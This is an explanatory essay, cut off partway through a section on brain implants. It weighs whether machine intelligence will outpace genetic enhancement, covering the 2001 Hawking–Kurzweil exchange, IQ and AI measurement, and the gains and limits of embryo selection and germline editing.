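# Will machine intelligence outpace biological enhancement, and will civilisation move to machines?

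## What is being compared, and what would it mean for civilisation to move to machines?

Machine intelligence is the ability of computers to do what otherwise takes human thought. Biological enhancement means raising human ability by changing the body, chiefly by selecting embryos by their genes or by editing DNA. Physicists, computer scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about which will advance faster, and some expect machines to advance so much faster that civilisation will come to run on them. The two routes differ in their substrate, the physical material in which a mind or an institution's thinking runs. Biological enhancement relies on neurons and machine intelligence on computer chips, though an institution such as a bank already uses both. Brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between a living brain and a computer, also combine the two and need a separate name.

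### The exchange of September 2001

On 1 September 2001, the English-language press picked up an interview that the physicist Stephen Hawking had given to the German magazine Focus. The Associated Press' *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) reported his advice that people should improve themselves through genetic engineering if they hoped to compete with artificial intelligence. A day later, Carrell's *Hawking* (2001), in the London Independent, reported much the same advice, with links between brain and computer as an alternative. Both reports quoted Hawking on genetic engineering: "we should follow this road if we want biological systems to remain superior".

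In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, published on 5 September, Kurzweil (2001), an inventor who writes about the future of computing, called genetically engineering people through the birth cycle "absurdly slow". He argued that machines would surpass human intelligence before the first engineered generation grew up. He agreed with Hawking that brains should be connected to computers, which he had recommended for years.

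Kurzweil's website then asked Hawking for his original words, which Angelica (2001) published on 14 September in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. Highfield (2001) printed the same answer in the Daily Telegraph that October, in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*. In it Hawking grants that genetic engineering will improve the human race, but slowly, because a change to the genetic code takes about 18 years to show its effect. Computers, he says, double their speed and memory every 18 months. He sees a real danger that they will develop intelligence and take over, and he calls it urgent to develop direct connections to the brain, so that computers add to human intelligence rather than oppose it. The answer does not contain the line about following this road. Angelica blamed the misquotation on translation from English to German and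 back.

The quarrel over genetics arose largely from misreporting. Both men thought genetics was slow, and Kurzweil said the corrected version was closer to his own thinking. They did disagree about the outcome. Hawking feared a takeover, while Kurzweil did not regard strong AI as a fate to avoid and described it as a human and technological civilisation taking its next step in evolution.

### Pace and destination

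The exchange mixes the claim that machines gain ability faster than people can with the claim that civilisation will end up on machines. Focus asked Hawking which species would more probably follow mankind, robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered super-race. That question concerns the second claim, but Hawking answered mostly with figures about pace.

Comparing 18 years with 18 months shows less than it seems to, because 18 years is the delay before the first engineered people reach adulthood, while 18 months is the time computers take to double in speed and memory. Twelve doublings in 18 years multiply speed and memory by 4,096, but a computer with 4,096 times the memory does not think 4,096 times as well. The delay doesn't determine how much abler the engineered people would be, and once the first cohort has grown up, another can follow every year.

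Kurzweil's stronger argument was about limits. He estimated that the electronic circuits of 2001 already ran 100 million times faster than the electrochemical signals between neurons. Machines can also share what they have learned instantly, while a brain built from DNA keeps a relatively fixed architecture. This argument would count against gene therapy in adults too, even though it avoids the 18-year wait. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise put the limits of machine hardware far above those of any enhanced cortex. He added that smarter people would do better computer science, so enhancement would lead machines to overtake them sooner. He still favoured enhancement because he thought a more competent humanity would manage the transition better.

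Even if all of that is right, it doesn't settle whether civilisation will move to machines. When Hawking repeated his comparison years later in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he added that humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". The claim that humans would be superseded needs a separate argument. A forklift lifts more than any person, and no drug or training will close the gap, but people still own the warehouse and decide how it runs.

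One could object that a forklift makes no decisions, and that intelligence is the ability that puts someone in charge. Hawking's own work offers a closer comparison. In his lecture *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) estimated that human genes hold about a hundred million bits of useful information and a large national library about ten trillion, a hundred thousand times as much. He reckoned that human DNA had gained roughly one bit a year since our ape ancestors, while new books in English added something like a hundred billion bits a year, most of them worthless. Civilisation's memory moved to paper, but its readers, owners and rulers were still people. A library cannot act on the information it holds, whereas a capable AI system might. To show that civilisation would move to machines, the claim about pace needs a further premise, that some mechanism, such as competition or delegation,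 turns greater ability into control.

Civilisation could also move to machines without machine intelligence outpacing biological enhancement. In the same lecture, Hawking suggested that machines could eventually replace DNA-based life because they would last long enough to travel to other stars, where they could mine material and build more machines. This argument depends on the machines' durability, so it would apply even if they were no cleverer than their makers.

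### Three kinds of move

"Civilisation moves to machines" could describe at least three different events, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

**Migration of work** happens when tasks and decisions pass from people to machines while the people remain biological. A driver who follows her phone's directions without looking at a map has handed over a small decision, though she still chose where to go. One would measure how far this has gone by the number of tasks that machines finish without anyone redoing them, the hours of paid labour that disappear or change, the share of loan applications that no employee reads, and how often supervisors overrule the software. High test scores for the software would show only that work could migrate to it.

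**Migration of persons** means that individual people continue their lives as minds running on computers. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to behave as that brain would. An emulation of a particular person is called an upload. In The Conversation, Bostrom described a procedure in which technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly, image the slices under microscopes and extract a map of the neural connections. They would then combine the map with models of how each type of neuron functions and run the result on a powerful computer. He expected the first versions to be crude, with distorted and only roughly human minds.

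The first evidence for this move would have to be an emulation that remembers and behaves as one known individual did, on tests that a good impersonator would fail. There would then have to be many such uploads, since a handful would not make a civilisation. Even a faultless upload would leave open whether the person had survived or only been copied, and it is hard to see how a behavioural test could decide that.

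**Succession** is the case in which machine minds that were never human become the main bearers of civilisation. It resembles a family shop where the grandchildren bring in outside managers, until eventually the shop keeps its name and customers but nobody from the family works there or has a vote. Evidence of succession would be machines that hold property, direct institutions and design their own successors without needing anyone's permission. The most telling sign is probably whether people could still take the decisions back. If they could but chose not to, that is migration of work, however complete. Succession is well under way if they couldn't and the institutions would run on without them. The definition also requires minds, so it would matter whether the machines had any experience at all.

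None of these requires the others. People might stop working but still own everything and vote on how to use it. Uploads might arrive even if artificial intelligence had stalled. Hawking's self-copying machines would be succession without uploads. The hybrid brains that Kurzweil expected to become almost wholly nonbiological would be a gradual migration of people.

### The missing common unit

Testing the pace claim looks like a matter of drawing two lines on one graph, ability against time. The trouble is the vertical axis.

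Psychologists usually report human ability as an intelligence quotient, or IQ. Someone sits a test, and the scorer compares the result with those of a reference group of the same age. Two numbers describe the group: its average, and its standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average (it is the square root of the average squared distance from it). If a person scores x on a test where the group's average is m and its standard deviation is s, then

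IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s.

If the average on a test is 40 correct answers and the standard deviation is 8, a person with 56 correct answers is two standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of 130 on a scale where the average is 100 and each standard deviation is 15 points. The 15 is a convention, and some tests use a different number. *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, a review of IQ studies in people with an inherited metabolic disorder, gives 15 points for the widely used Wechsler tests and 16 for two others. Scores follow a bell curve, so on the 15-point scale about 68% of people score between 85 and 115. Roughly 84% score below 115, about 2% score 130 or higher, and about one person in 740 reaches 145.

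An IQ score therefore shows how a person ranks against others. The psychologist Richard Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, contrasts IQ points with inches and grams, which have a true zero, so that 100 units are twice 50. Someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than someone with 100, and a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* treats the scores as ordinal at best, like finishing places in a race, which give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Haier calls IQ an interval scale, on which equal differences in score should mean equal differences in intelligence, but his own example of the three-point rises contradicts this, so the two accounts are closer than their terms suggest.

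This is a particular problem for measuring enhancement. A gain of 15 points would move an average person to the 84th percentile of today's unenhanced population. If a whole generation gained 15 points and test-makers then updated their reference group, as they do from time to time, the average would return to 100 and the scores would no longer show the gain. Very high scores present another problem. An IQ of 200 would correspond to about one person in 77 billion, but only about eight billion people are alive, so a forecast of such a score extends the bell curve beyond the range where there is anyone to rank against.

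Researchers measure AI by the share of questions a system answers correctly, or by the length of task it can finish, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The second measure is based on human performance, but Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that it relies on a narrow sample of people and doesn't provide a common scale for different kinds of thinking. The results they collected conflict. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the field averaged about 70% and leading models 85 to 88%, while tests of AI agents from 2025 put the best systems at only 50 to 70% of human performance. These scores date quickly, but later ones can conflict for the same reason, which is that "human level" depends on which tasks and people the tester picks.

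Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% using the kinds of test psychologists give people. The resulting profiles are uneven. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the systems of 2024 and 2025 as strong on knowledge but badly deficient in some foundations, including long-term memory storage.

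Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reject using human tests to evaluate machines. They note that a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Comparing scores across groups requires measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same underlying trait have the same probability of every score, whichever group they come from. Formally, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where X is the score, ξ the trait, g the group and F the distribution of scores. Without measurement invariance, equal scores need not mean equal traits. For example, designers of personality tests word some items in reverse, so a language model that picks the same option every time gets a middling total, and human averages are often middling too.

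The objection that machines and people may not share the trait being measured is a good one against statements such as "this model has an IQ of 130". It is much weaker against counts of finished work, because a client who wants a correct tax return need not care whether the machine and the accountant share a trait. The movement of work to machines can therefore be measured without a theory of intelligence, but testing the general claim that machines are becoming more intelligent than people requires one.

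Some researchers are trying to build a common scale of ability by rating the demands of tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics that rate how much a question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge and understanding other minds, from 0 (nothing) to 5 and above. A puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone moved behind her back may rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for arithmetic. A system's abilities are then placed on the same scales, regardless of how other systems or people rank. Romero and colleagues relate such levels to the human population with the formula L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task. If the base B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do has level 1, and one that one person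 in a thousand can do has level 3.

The scale has two weaknesses. Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues have a language model estimate p from school and cognitive tests taken by particular groups, which means the scale depends partly on an AI system's guesses about people. Also, with base 10, a task that only one living person can do falls just below level 10. For harder tasks, where the claim about pace matters most, p is zero and the formula gives no level. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which grades tasks in a similar way, does not claim that its levels match fixed shares of the population.

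It is easy to find a unit with a true zero if it only has to measure a narrow ability. Haier, for example, cites a proposal to replace intelligence scores with reaction times in milliseconds. But in 2001 machines already had the 100-million-fold advantage in circuit speed that Kurzweil claimed for them, and no computer could do most of an office worker's morning tasks. For now, we can compare enhanced people and machines only by which tasks each could do and in what year.

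## How much can genetic selection and editing raise human intelligence?

Embryo selection, which uses genetic scores to choose which IVF embryo to implant, is the only genetic method of raising intelligence that parents can already buy. It changes no DNA, so parents can only choose among the embryos they have produced. More powerful methods would repeat the selection over several generations in the laboratory or edit the DNA, but these remain experimental. Estimates of the gain range from two or three IQ points to more than a hundred, mostly because they assume very different technology.

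### How a polygenic score works

Human DNA differs from person to person at millions of places, usually by a single chemical letter. Almost none of these common variants affects intelligence much on its own, so researchers add up the small effects of many variants. The total is called a polygenic score, and it predicts a trait.

To build one, researchers collect DNA and test results from several hundred thousand people. At each place they count how many copies of one version a person carries. The count is 0, 1 or 2, because people have two sets of chromosomes. The researchers then measure how much test results rise or fall per copy, and that slope becomes the variant's weight. Neighbouring variants tend to pass from parent to child together, so a program adjusts the weights to avoid counting one signal several times over, and shrinks those that are probably noise. The score is

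S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ,

where each x is a count of copies and each w its weight. Suppose a score used only three variants, with weights of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. An embryo with 2, 1 and 0 copies would score 0.5, and a sibling with 1, 0 and 2 copies would score 0.7 and rank higher. Nucleus Genomics, an American company that sells embryo scores, does the same sum with about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026). Companies often advertise their use of artificial intelligence, but *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, a critical essay, points out that the end product is still a weighted sum or something very close to it.

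Researchers then test the score on people whose data they did not use to build it. They report its accuracy as R², the share of the variation in the trait that the score accounts for. The same essay cites work on 813 traits in UK Biobank, a British health database, where the average R² was only 1.6%. Intelligence scores have done much better. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports an R² of 16.4% for a reasoning test in the same database.

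The weights in a polygenic score are based on associations, so a variant in the score may only be near the one that affects the brain. This matters little for ranking embryos, because the two variants are usually inherited together, but it matters a great deal for editing, because changing the wrong variant would not produce the expected effect.

### Why siblings are harder to tell apart

Embryo selection compares siblings, but genetic scores predict differences between unrelated people partly for reasons that have nothing to do with a child's own genes. Parents who carry variants linked to high test results may also buy more books and pay for better schools, so their children do well partly because of upbringing. Some variants are more common in ethnic groups or social classes that prospered for other reasons. Educated people also tend to marry each other, which concentrates favourable variants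 in the same families and makes each variant's effect look larger than it is.

Siblings share their parents, their ancestry and most of their home life. Chance decides which sibling inherits which copy of a variant, so if the one with the higher polygenic score also tends to do better, DNA is probably the reason. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an essay on the companies in this market, argues that this sibling test is especially important for them because their product is a comparison of genomes from one family. King's College London's *what do polygenic scores really predict* defends using family effects in most other kinds of prediction, but accepts that embryo selection is the exception.

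Estimates vary of how much accuracy polygenic scores lose when they are used to compare siblings. Lin, Procopio and colleagues, in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, attributed about half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes to differences between families. Scores for height and body mass lost less. The newer score in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* also lost less accuracy. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it had test results 0.41 standard deviations higher among unrelated people and 0.36 higher among 4,642 pairs of siblings, which correspond to R² values of about 16% and 13%. The two studies may differ partly because of what their scores measure, since years of schooling depend more on family circumstances than answers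 to reasoning puzzles do.

Siblings also differ less from each other than strangers do, which would limit selection even if the score were equally accurate for both. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026), in *PEStimate*, a calculator for embryo screening, write an embryo's score as

s = c + x,

where c is the average of the two parents' scores and x is the embryo's own luck in the draw. All the embryos of a couple have the same c, so only x can be selected. If parents pair up at random with respect to the score, x accounts for half of the variance found in the whole population.

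Parents don't pair up entirely at random. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* notes that when people choose partners who resemble them in the trait itself, their children are genetically more alike, which leaves less variance to select from. This does not happen if couples match on something with no genetic basis, such as inherited social class. Researchers dispute which kind of matching is more common, so the assumption of one half is reasonable but may be slightly too high.

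### What the top embryo gains

The ranking takes place within an ordinary IVF cycle. Doctors retrieve eggs, and the laboratory fertilises them and grows the embryos for several days. An embryologist then removes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which will become the placenta. A laboratory copies and reads the cells' DNA, often filling gaps from the parents' genomes, and computes the scores. Ishii (2026) points out in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that the removed cells do not always match the inner cells that become the child. This mismatch adds some error to the reading.

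The expected gain over an average embryo from the same parents follows from three quantities:

gain = e(n) × 15 × √(R²/2).

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. Multiplying it by √R² gives the spread of predicted IQ across a population, and the 2 under the root reduces this to the spread among siblings. The remaining term, e(n), is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

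In September 2026 Nucleus claimed an R² of 0.19 among siblings. Half of that is 0.095, and its square root is 0.308. Multiplying by 15 gives a standard deviation of 4.6 IQ points among one couple's embryos. The top embryo of five is then expected to be 1.16 × 4.6, or about 5 points, above the couple's average, and the top of ten about 7 points above it.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., Cell, 2019) found a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from selecting among five embryos. The formula gives the same result if R² is about 0.04. Since then, the claimed R² has grown nearly fivefold but the gain has only doubled, because it depends on the square root of R².

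The figures below come from the formula. The last column assumes a score that captures half of all variation in IQ, which is roughly all that the additive effects of genes are thought to explain.

| Embryos | e(n) | Gain at R² = 0.04 | Gain at R² = 0.19 | Gain at R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
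| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.9 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. At the R² that Nucleus claims, going from five embryos to ten adds 1.7 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds 3.4. A woman typically produces a handful of usable embryos in one cycle, so current couples would expect the gains in the upper rows, and the gains in the lower rows would require a new source of eggs.

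Better scores can also add only a limited amount. The news site Freedom Bunker reported that Nucleus told customers its score captures about 62% of the genetic variance that comes from common variants. If 62% corresponds to an R² of 0.19, a score that captured all of that variance would have an R² of about 0.31, and the gain with ten embryos would rise from 7 points to 9. Gwern's *Embryo selection*, a long essay on the economics of the procedure, had earlier reached the same ceiling of 9 points from separate estimates of how much common variants explain. Reaching the 11.5 points in the last column would also require rare variants, whose effects are hard to estimate because so few people carry each one.

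All these gains occur only if the chosen embryo becomes a child. Many transfers fail, even when the embryo has the normal number of chromosomes, and the clinic then has to use the next-ranked embryo. The size of the gain therefore depends on how many of the embryos would have led to a birth, which nobody knows beforehand.

Putting the average number of births into the formula overstates the benefit, as Klausner and colleagues prove for disease risk. An example with IQ shows why. If a couple's embryos would yield either one birth or three, with equal chances, the average is two, and e(2) is 0.56. But with one possible birth there is no choice and no gain, and with three the best is expected to be 0.85 standard deviations above average, so the couple's expected gain is half of 0.85, or 0.42.

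In one comparison, Klausner and colleagues set the chance of a live birth at 40% per embryo. If the IQ formula uses that rate and excludes cycles in which no embryo succeeds, five embryos yield a gain of 2.4 points instead of 5.4, and ten yield 4.5 instead of 7.1. At a rate of 60%, five embryos yield 3.6 points. Failed transfers can therefore reduce a couple's gain by as much as the improvement in scores since 2019 has increased it.

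### The argument over Nucleus

Freedom Bunker reported that when Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, announced the company's new models on 18 September 2026, he claimed they could optimise an embryo's DNA for 14 IQ points. That number is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. On a symmetrical bell curve, the best is expected to be as far above the average as the worst is below it. Here that distance is 7.1 points, so the gap is 14.2 points, close to the 14.3 in the company's whitepaper. With five embryos, the gap is 10.8 points.

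The fair comparison is with an average embryo, because without a score the clinic picks by appearance and chromosome count, which is effectively random with respect to intelligence. The company's own methods put the gain over an average embryo at 7.2 points when choosing from ten, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The whitepaper's arithmetic is sound, but the advertised number is about twice as large because it compares the best embryo with the worst, which no couple would pick on purpose.

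A separate dispute concerns the test behind the 19%. The "IQ" that Nucleus predicts is UK Biobank's test of verbal and numerical reasoning, in which volunteers have two minutes for 13 questions. Such a short test is noisy, and the company adjusted for this by dividing the R² by the test's reliability, the share of variation in results that reflects stable differences between people. In *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, for instance, the reliability was 0.61, which raises the variation explained among siblings from 13% of test results to about 21% of the ability behind them.

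This correction is legitimate because parents care about a child's ability, not luck in a two-minute quiz. But it removes only the noise and can't show that the quiz measures the same thing as a full intelligence test. If the quiz measures something different, the formula overestimates the gain in IQ.

Ancestry matters more for many customers, because Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. Variants that are usually inherited together in one population may be inherited together less often in another, which makes the variants the score counts a poorer guide to the ones that affect intelligence. In validation work, a comparable score kept about 66% of its effect in African Americans. The gain shrinks in the same proportion, so 7 points would become a little under 5.

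The National Advertising Division is a body through which the American advertising industry regulates itself. On 11 September 2026, a week before the new models appeared, it recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found that the company hadn't shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ in a group. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) lists disease risk, height and eye colour among the other predictions that the division found overstated. Nucleus said it would appeal and called the division's conclusions impossible to reconcile. Freedom Bunker could find no ruling on the appeal.

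The division was right about identifying the smartest embryo, even if every figure from Nucleus is correct. Suppose siblings' intelligence varies half as much as the population's, as their scores do. At an R² of 0.19, the higher-scoring of two siblings would be the more intelligent about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With five embryos, an average gain of 5 points would still leave about a 30% chance that the child from the top-scoring one ended up below the family's average. Karavani and colleagues found a similar pattern for height in real families with many children, where most of the children with the top score were not the tallest.

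The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for fertility doctors in the United States, concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was "nascent and unproven" and that clinics should not yet use it. According to Radar Digital, the society also considers selection for traits such as intelligence to be outside reproductive medicine. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticises the company for selling an old procedure as optimisation and making genetic counselling optional.

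The lack of proof is partly unavoidable, because nobody has followed selected children to an age at which an IQ test predicts much. The projected gains come from models and from adults already in databases. A trial begun now would take well over a decade. Sibling data are the best available substitute, and they support an average effect, but they can't show whether selection causes harm that the models leave out. Ishii, for example, cites a 2022 report linking higher IQ causally to a greater risk of Parkinson's disease. Even if that link is real, selecting on a Parkinson's score as well as the intelligence score might address the risk, though selection on each would be weaker.

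The law on embryo selection varies by country. Ishii reviewed the rules in ten countries with large IVF sectors and found that the United States has no specific regulation, so clinics there are allowed to screen for intelligence. By Ishii's figures, the United States accounted for only about 7% of the ten countries' IVF cycles in 2019. Britain explicitly bans polygenic selection. China, Japan, Australia and the four large countries of western continental Europe probably don't permit it, while Russia might allow it for disease. The European fertility society, ESHRE, doesn't support clinical use of polygenic selection.

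### Selecting again before anyone is born

Animal breeders produce large changes by repeating weak selection over many generations. In 2014, Zuidhof and colleagues showed the effect in meat chickens by raising old and new strains together on the same feed. Birds from the 2005 strain grew to more than four times the weight of birds from the 1957 strain. This approach wouldn't work in humans, because they take too long to grow up and choose their own partners. Iterated embryo selection is a proposed way to avoid both problems by producing the successive generations as cells in a laboratory.

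The researcher Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom set out the steps in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). A laboratory would:

1. score a batch of embryos and keep the best,
2. take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm,
3. combine these to make new embryos,
4. repeat until enough change has accumulated, and only then implant an embryo.

They thought that each round might take six months or less, so ten generations could fit into a few years.

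They also estimated the gain from a single round of selection, assuming that predicted IQ varies among sibling embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which the formula gives for an R² of 0.5. Choosing one embryo in two would then gain 4.2 points, one in ten 11.5, one in a hundred 18.8 and one in a thousand 24.3. They estimated a gain of less than 65 points from five generations of choosing one in ten, and less than 130 from ten generations. Both are upper limits because each round uses up some of the variation available to the next.

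Choosing the best of a thousand embryos gains 24 points. Choosing the best of ten five times over uses only 50 embryos along a line and could gain twice as much, because crossing the selected embryos brings together favourable variants that no single embryo in the first batch had. In a single round, even the best of a thousand siblings inherits only some of the favourable variants its two parents carry.

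The largest figures deserve little trust as forecasts of intelligence. An IQ of 230, like one of 200, has no meaning as a rank. The estimates also assume a nearly perfect polygenic score. At the R² that Nucleus claims, the first round would gain about 7 points instead of 11.5. Later rounds would gain progressively less, because chromosomes swap segments when eggs and sperm form, and this gradually separates the variants that the score counts from the ones that affect intelligence. Breeders correct for this by measuring grown animals and recalculating the score's weights. A laboratory that ran ten generations without producing an adult would not have the measurements to do so.

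Additive weights could also fail for someone who carries almost all the favourable variants. Researchers estimated the weights from ordinary people, who carry a mixture of favourable and unfavourable variants, and nobody knows whether the effects still add up at that extreme. The chickens are some evidence that selection can go far beyond the original range, but they also developed leg and heart problems. Breeders can discard a failed line of chickens, which would be unacceptable with people.

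The immediate obstacle is the second step, making eggs and sperm from stem cells. The cells must go through a process that normally takes years in an ovary or testis. They must erase the chemical marks on their DNA that regulate genes, lay down new ones in a male or female pattern, and halve their number of chromosomes. In 2012 Katsuhiko Hayashi, Mitinori Saitou and their colleagues in Japan produced mouse pups from eggs made from reprogrammed adult cells, and in 2016 Hayashi's group carried out the whole development of the mouse egg in a dish.

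Progress with human cells has been slower. In 2024 Saitou's laboratory reported growing very large numbers of human cells that had gone through the erasing stage, but these were still only precursors of eggs and sperm. In 2025 a group at Oregon Health & Science University took a different route. They removed the nuclei from donated human eggs, replaced them with nuclei from skin cells, and induced the eggs to discard half of their chromosomes. Sperm could fertilise the resulting eggs, and about 9% of those fertilised grew for six days, but their chromosomes were abnormal. The method might one day help infertile women, but it wouldn't supply hundreds of embryos, because each new egg uses up a donated one.

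If the stem-cell route succeeds, it will be possible to produce large batches of embryos before iterated selection, since they need only the first half of the technique. Selecting from a hundred embryos would raise the expected gain to about 11.6 points at an R² of 0.19, before losses. Iterated selection would also need proof that errors don't build up over many rounds in culture. British law does not allow clinics to use laboratory-made eggs or sperm in treatment. American law does not specifically ban them, but a clinic would still have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates treatments made from altered cells. Both methods are still being researched, and neither has led to a human birth.

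### Editing many variants at once

Germline editing changes the DNA in an embryo, egg or sperm so that the child inherits the change and can pass it on. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a short guide molecule to bring a protein to a chosen place in the genome, where the protein cuts the DNA and the cell repairs it. Newer base editors swap a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. In principle, editing avoids the main limit on selection because it can introduce a variant that neither parent has.

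In *Heritable polygenic editing*, published in Nature, Visscher and colleagues (2025) modelled how editing embryos would affect a person's lifetime risk of diseases including Alzheimer's, schizophrenia and coronary artery disease. They calculated that replacing a relatively small number of variants linked to these diseases with safer versions would produce very large reductions in risk. They expected the technique to become feasible within about three decades and called it speculative.

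Their paper was about disease, and its result applies poorly to intelligence. Some diseases have variants with large effects, and because illness appears only above some threshold of liability, a modest shift can move a person well below it. Intelligence has no such threshold, and its common variants have weak effects. A variant carried on half of all chromosomes that explained 0.02% of the variation in IQ would be one of the stronger ones, and each copy would add about 0.3 points. Matching the 7 points from selecting among ten embryos would take about 24 successful edits.

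That assumes that the editors change the variants that cause the difference. A score can use variants that are merely inherited along with the causal ones, but editing those variants does nothing. If one in four edited variants were causal, the same 7 points would take more than 90 edits. If each edit had a 99% chance of causing no damage, the chance that all 90 or so would cause none would be about 40%. Carmi, Greely and Mitchell raised the uncertainty about which variants are causal in a commentary that Nature published with the paper. They also stressed that a variant may protect against one disease and promote another.

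Editing can damage an embryo's chromosomes. Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) used CRISPR in human embryos to repair a mutation that causes blindness, and found that many of the cuts went unrepaired, often with the loss of part or all of the chromosome. Base editors should reduce that danger. An embryo may also start dividing before the editor has finished, which leaves a mixture of edited and unedited cells that a small biopsy can miss.

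Scientists have made dozens of edits at once in pigs bred as organ donors. They edited cultured cells, picked out those with the right changes, and made the animals by cloning. The equivalent for people would be to edit stem cells, check them thoroughly, and then turn them into eggs or sperm. Large-scale editing therefore probably depends on that last step, which is still missing and which iterated selection also needs.

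The only publicly known children from edited embryos were born in China after the biophysicist He Jiankui tried to make them resistant to HIV. He announced the birth of twins in November 2018, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison the following year. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. Baylis and colleagues (2020) surveyed national policies and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, a few of them with exceptions, and that no country expressly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used budget laws since the end of 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials, so none can lawfully go ahead.

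Private investors funded the field anyway. In 2025 the start-up Preventive announced nearly $30 million for research on editing embryos against inherited disease, and the entrepreneur Cathy Tie founded Manhattan Genomics with a similar aim. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, was more open about enhancement. None had announced a pregnancy by the end of that year. A company might move faster in a country without a ban, but it would still be uncertain which DNA letters to change. Researchers have barely begun to solve that problem for intelligence, though they have largely solved it for single-gene diseases.

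### From one child to a generation

Embryo selection can help the families who use it while barely changing the population average. IVF accounted for about 2.6% of American births in 2023, according to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology. If every couple using IVF had ten embryos, selected only for intelligence and gained the full 7 points, the average for all American children born that year would rise by 0.026 × 7, or 0.18 points. With five embryos and a 40% chance of birth from each, the average would rise by 0.06 points.

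A small rise in average IQ has a proportionally larger effect at the top of the range, because the bell curve falls steeply there. If a group's average rises from 100 to 107 and its spread stays the same, the share with an IQ above 145 slightly more than quadruples, from about one in 740 to one in 177. The share above 130 grows less than threefold, and the share above 160 grows more than sixfold.

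If parents always choose a high-scoring embryo, their children's scores vary less. The standard deviation narrows from 15 to about 14.5, which reduces the fourfold increase in the share above 145 to about 3.3-fold. If failed transfers cut the gain from choosing among ten embryos to 4.5 points, the share above 145 rises by a factor of about 2.5.

About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, and about 4,900 of them would be expected to have an IQ above 145. If the number of IVF children above that threshold quadrupled, the total would rise by around 400, or 8%. That may matter if a few exceptional people do a large share of the most valuable research, but IQ is only loosely linked to such work, and any effect on research would have to wait until the children grew up.

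Wider use would raise the number of children with very high IQs, but a stronger method could raise it more, even with few users. If every American couple selected from ten embryos and their children gained 7 IQ points, about 20,000 children a year would exceed 145. If only the present 2.6% used some future method that added 45 points, half of their children would exceed 145, or about 47,000 a year. Only iterated selection or very extensive editing could produce a gain that large, and both depend on knowledge and techniques that nobody yet has.

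## Could brain implants keep people level with machines?

A surgeon can fit a brain-computer interface in a working adult, whereas children selected or edited as embryos would need about two decades to grow up. Engineers can later improve the implant's software without another operation. Implants are therefore the best answer to the objection that biological enhancement is too slow, which is why Hawking and Kurzweil both favoured them in 2001. So far, though, implants have mainly helped people with paralysis to do things that healthy people do faster with their hands and voices.

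### How an implant reads and stimulates a brain

A neuron signals by firing a brief voltage pulse, which an electrode very close to it can detect. Most implants for typing or moving a cursor record from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, which stays active when someone tries to move a paralysed hand. During calibration, the participant attempts known movements while the implant records which neurons fire. A program called a decoder learns which firing patterns go with which movements, and converts new activity into cursor movements or letters.

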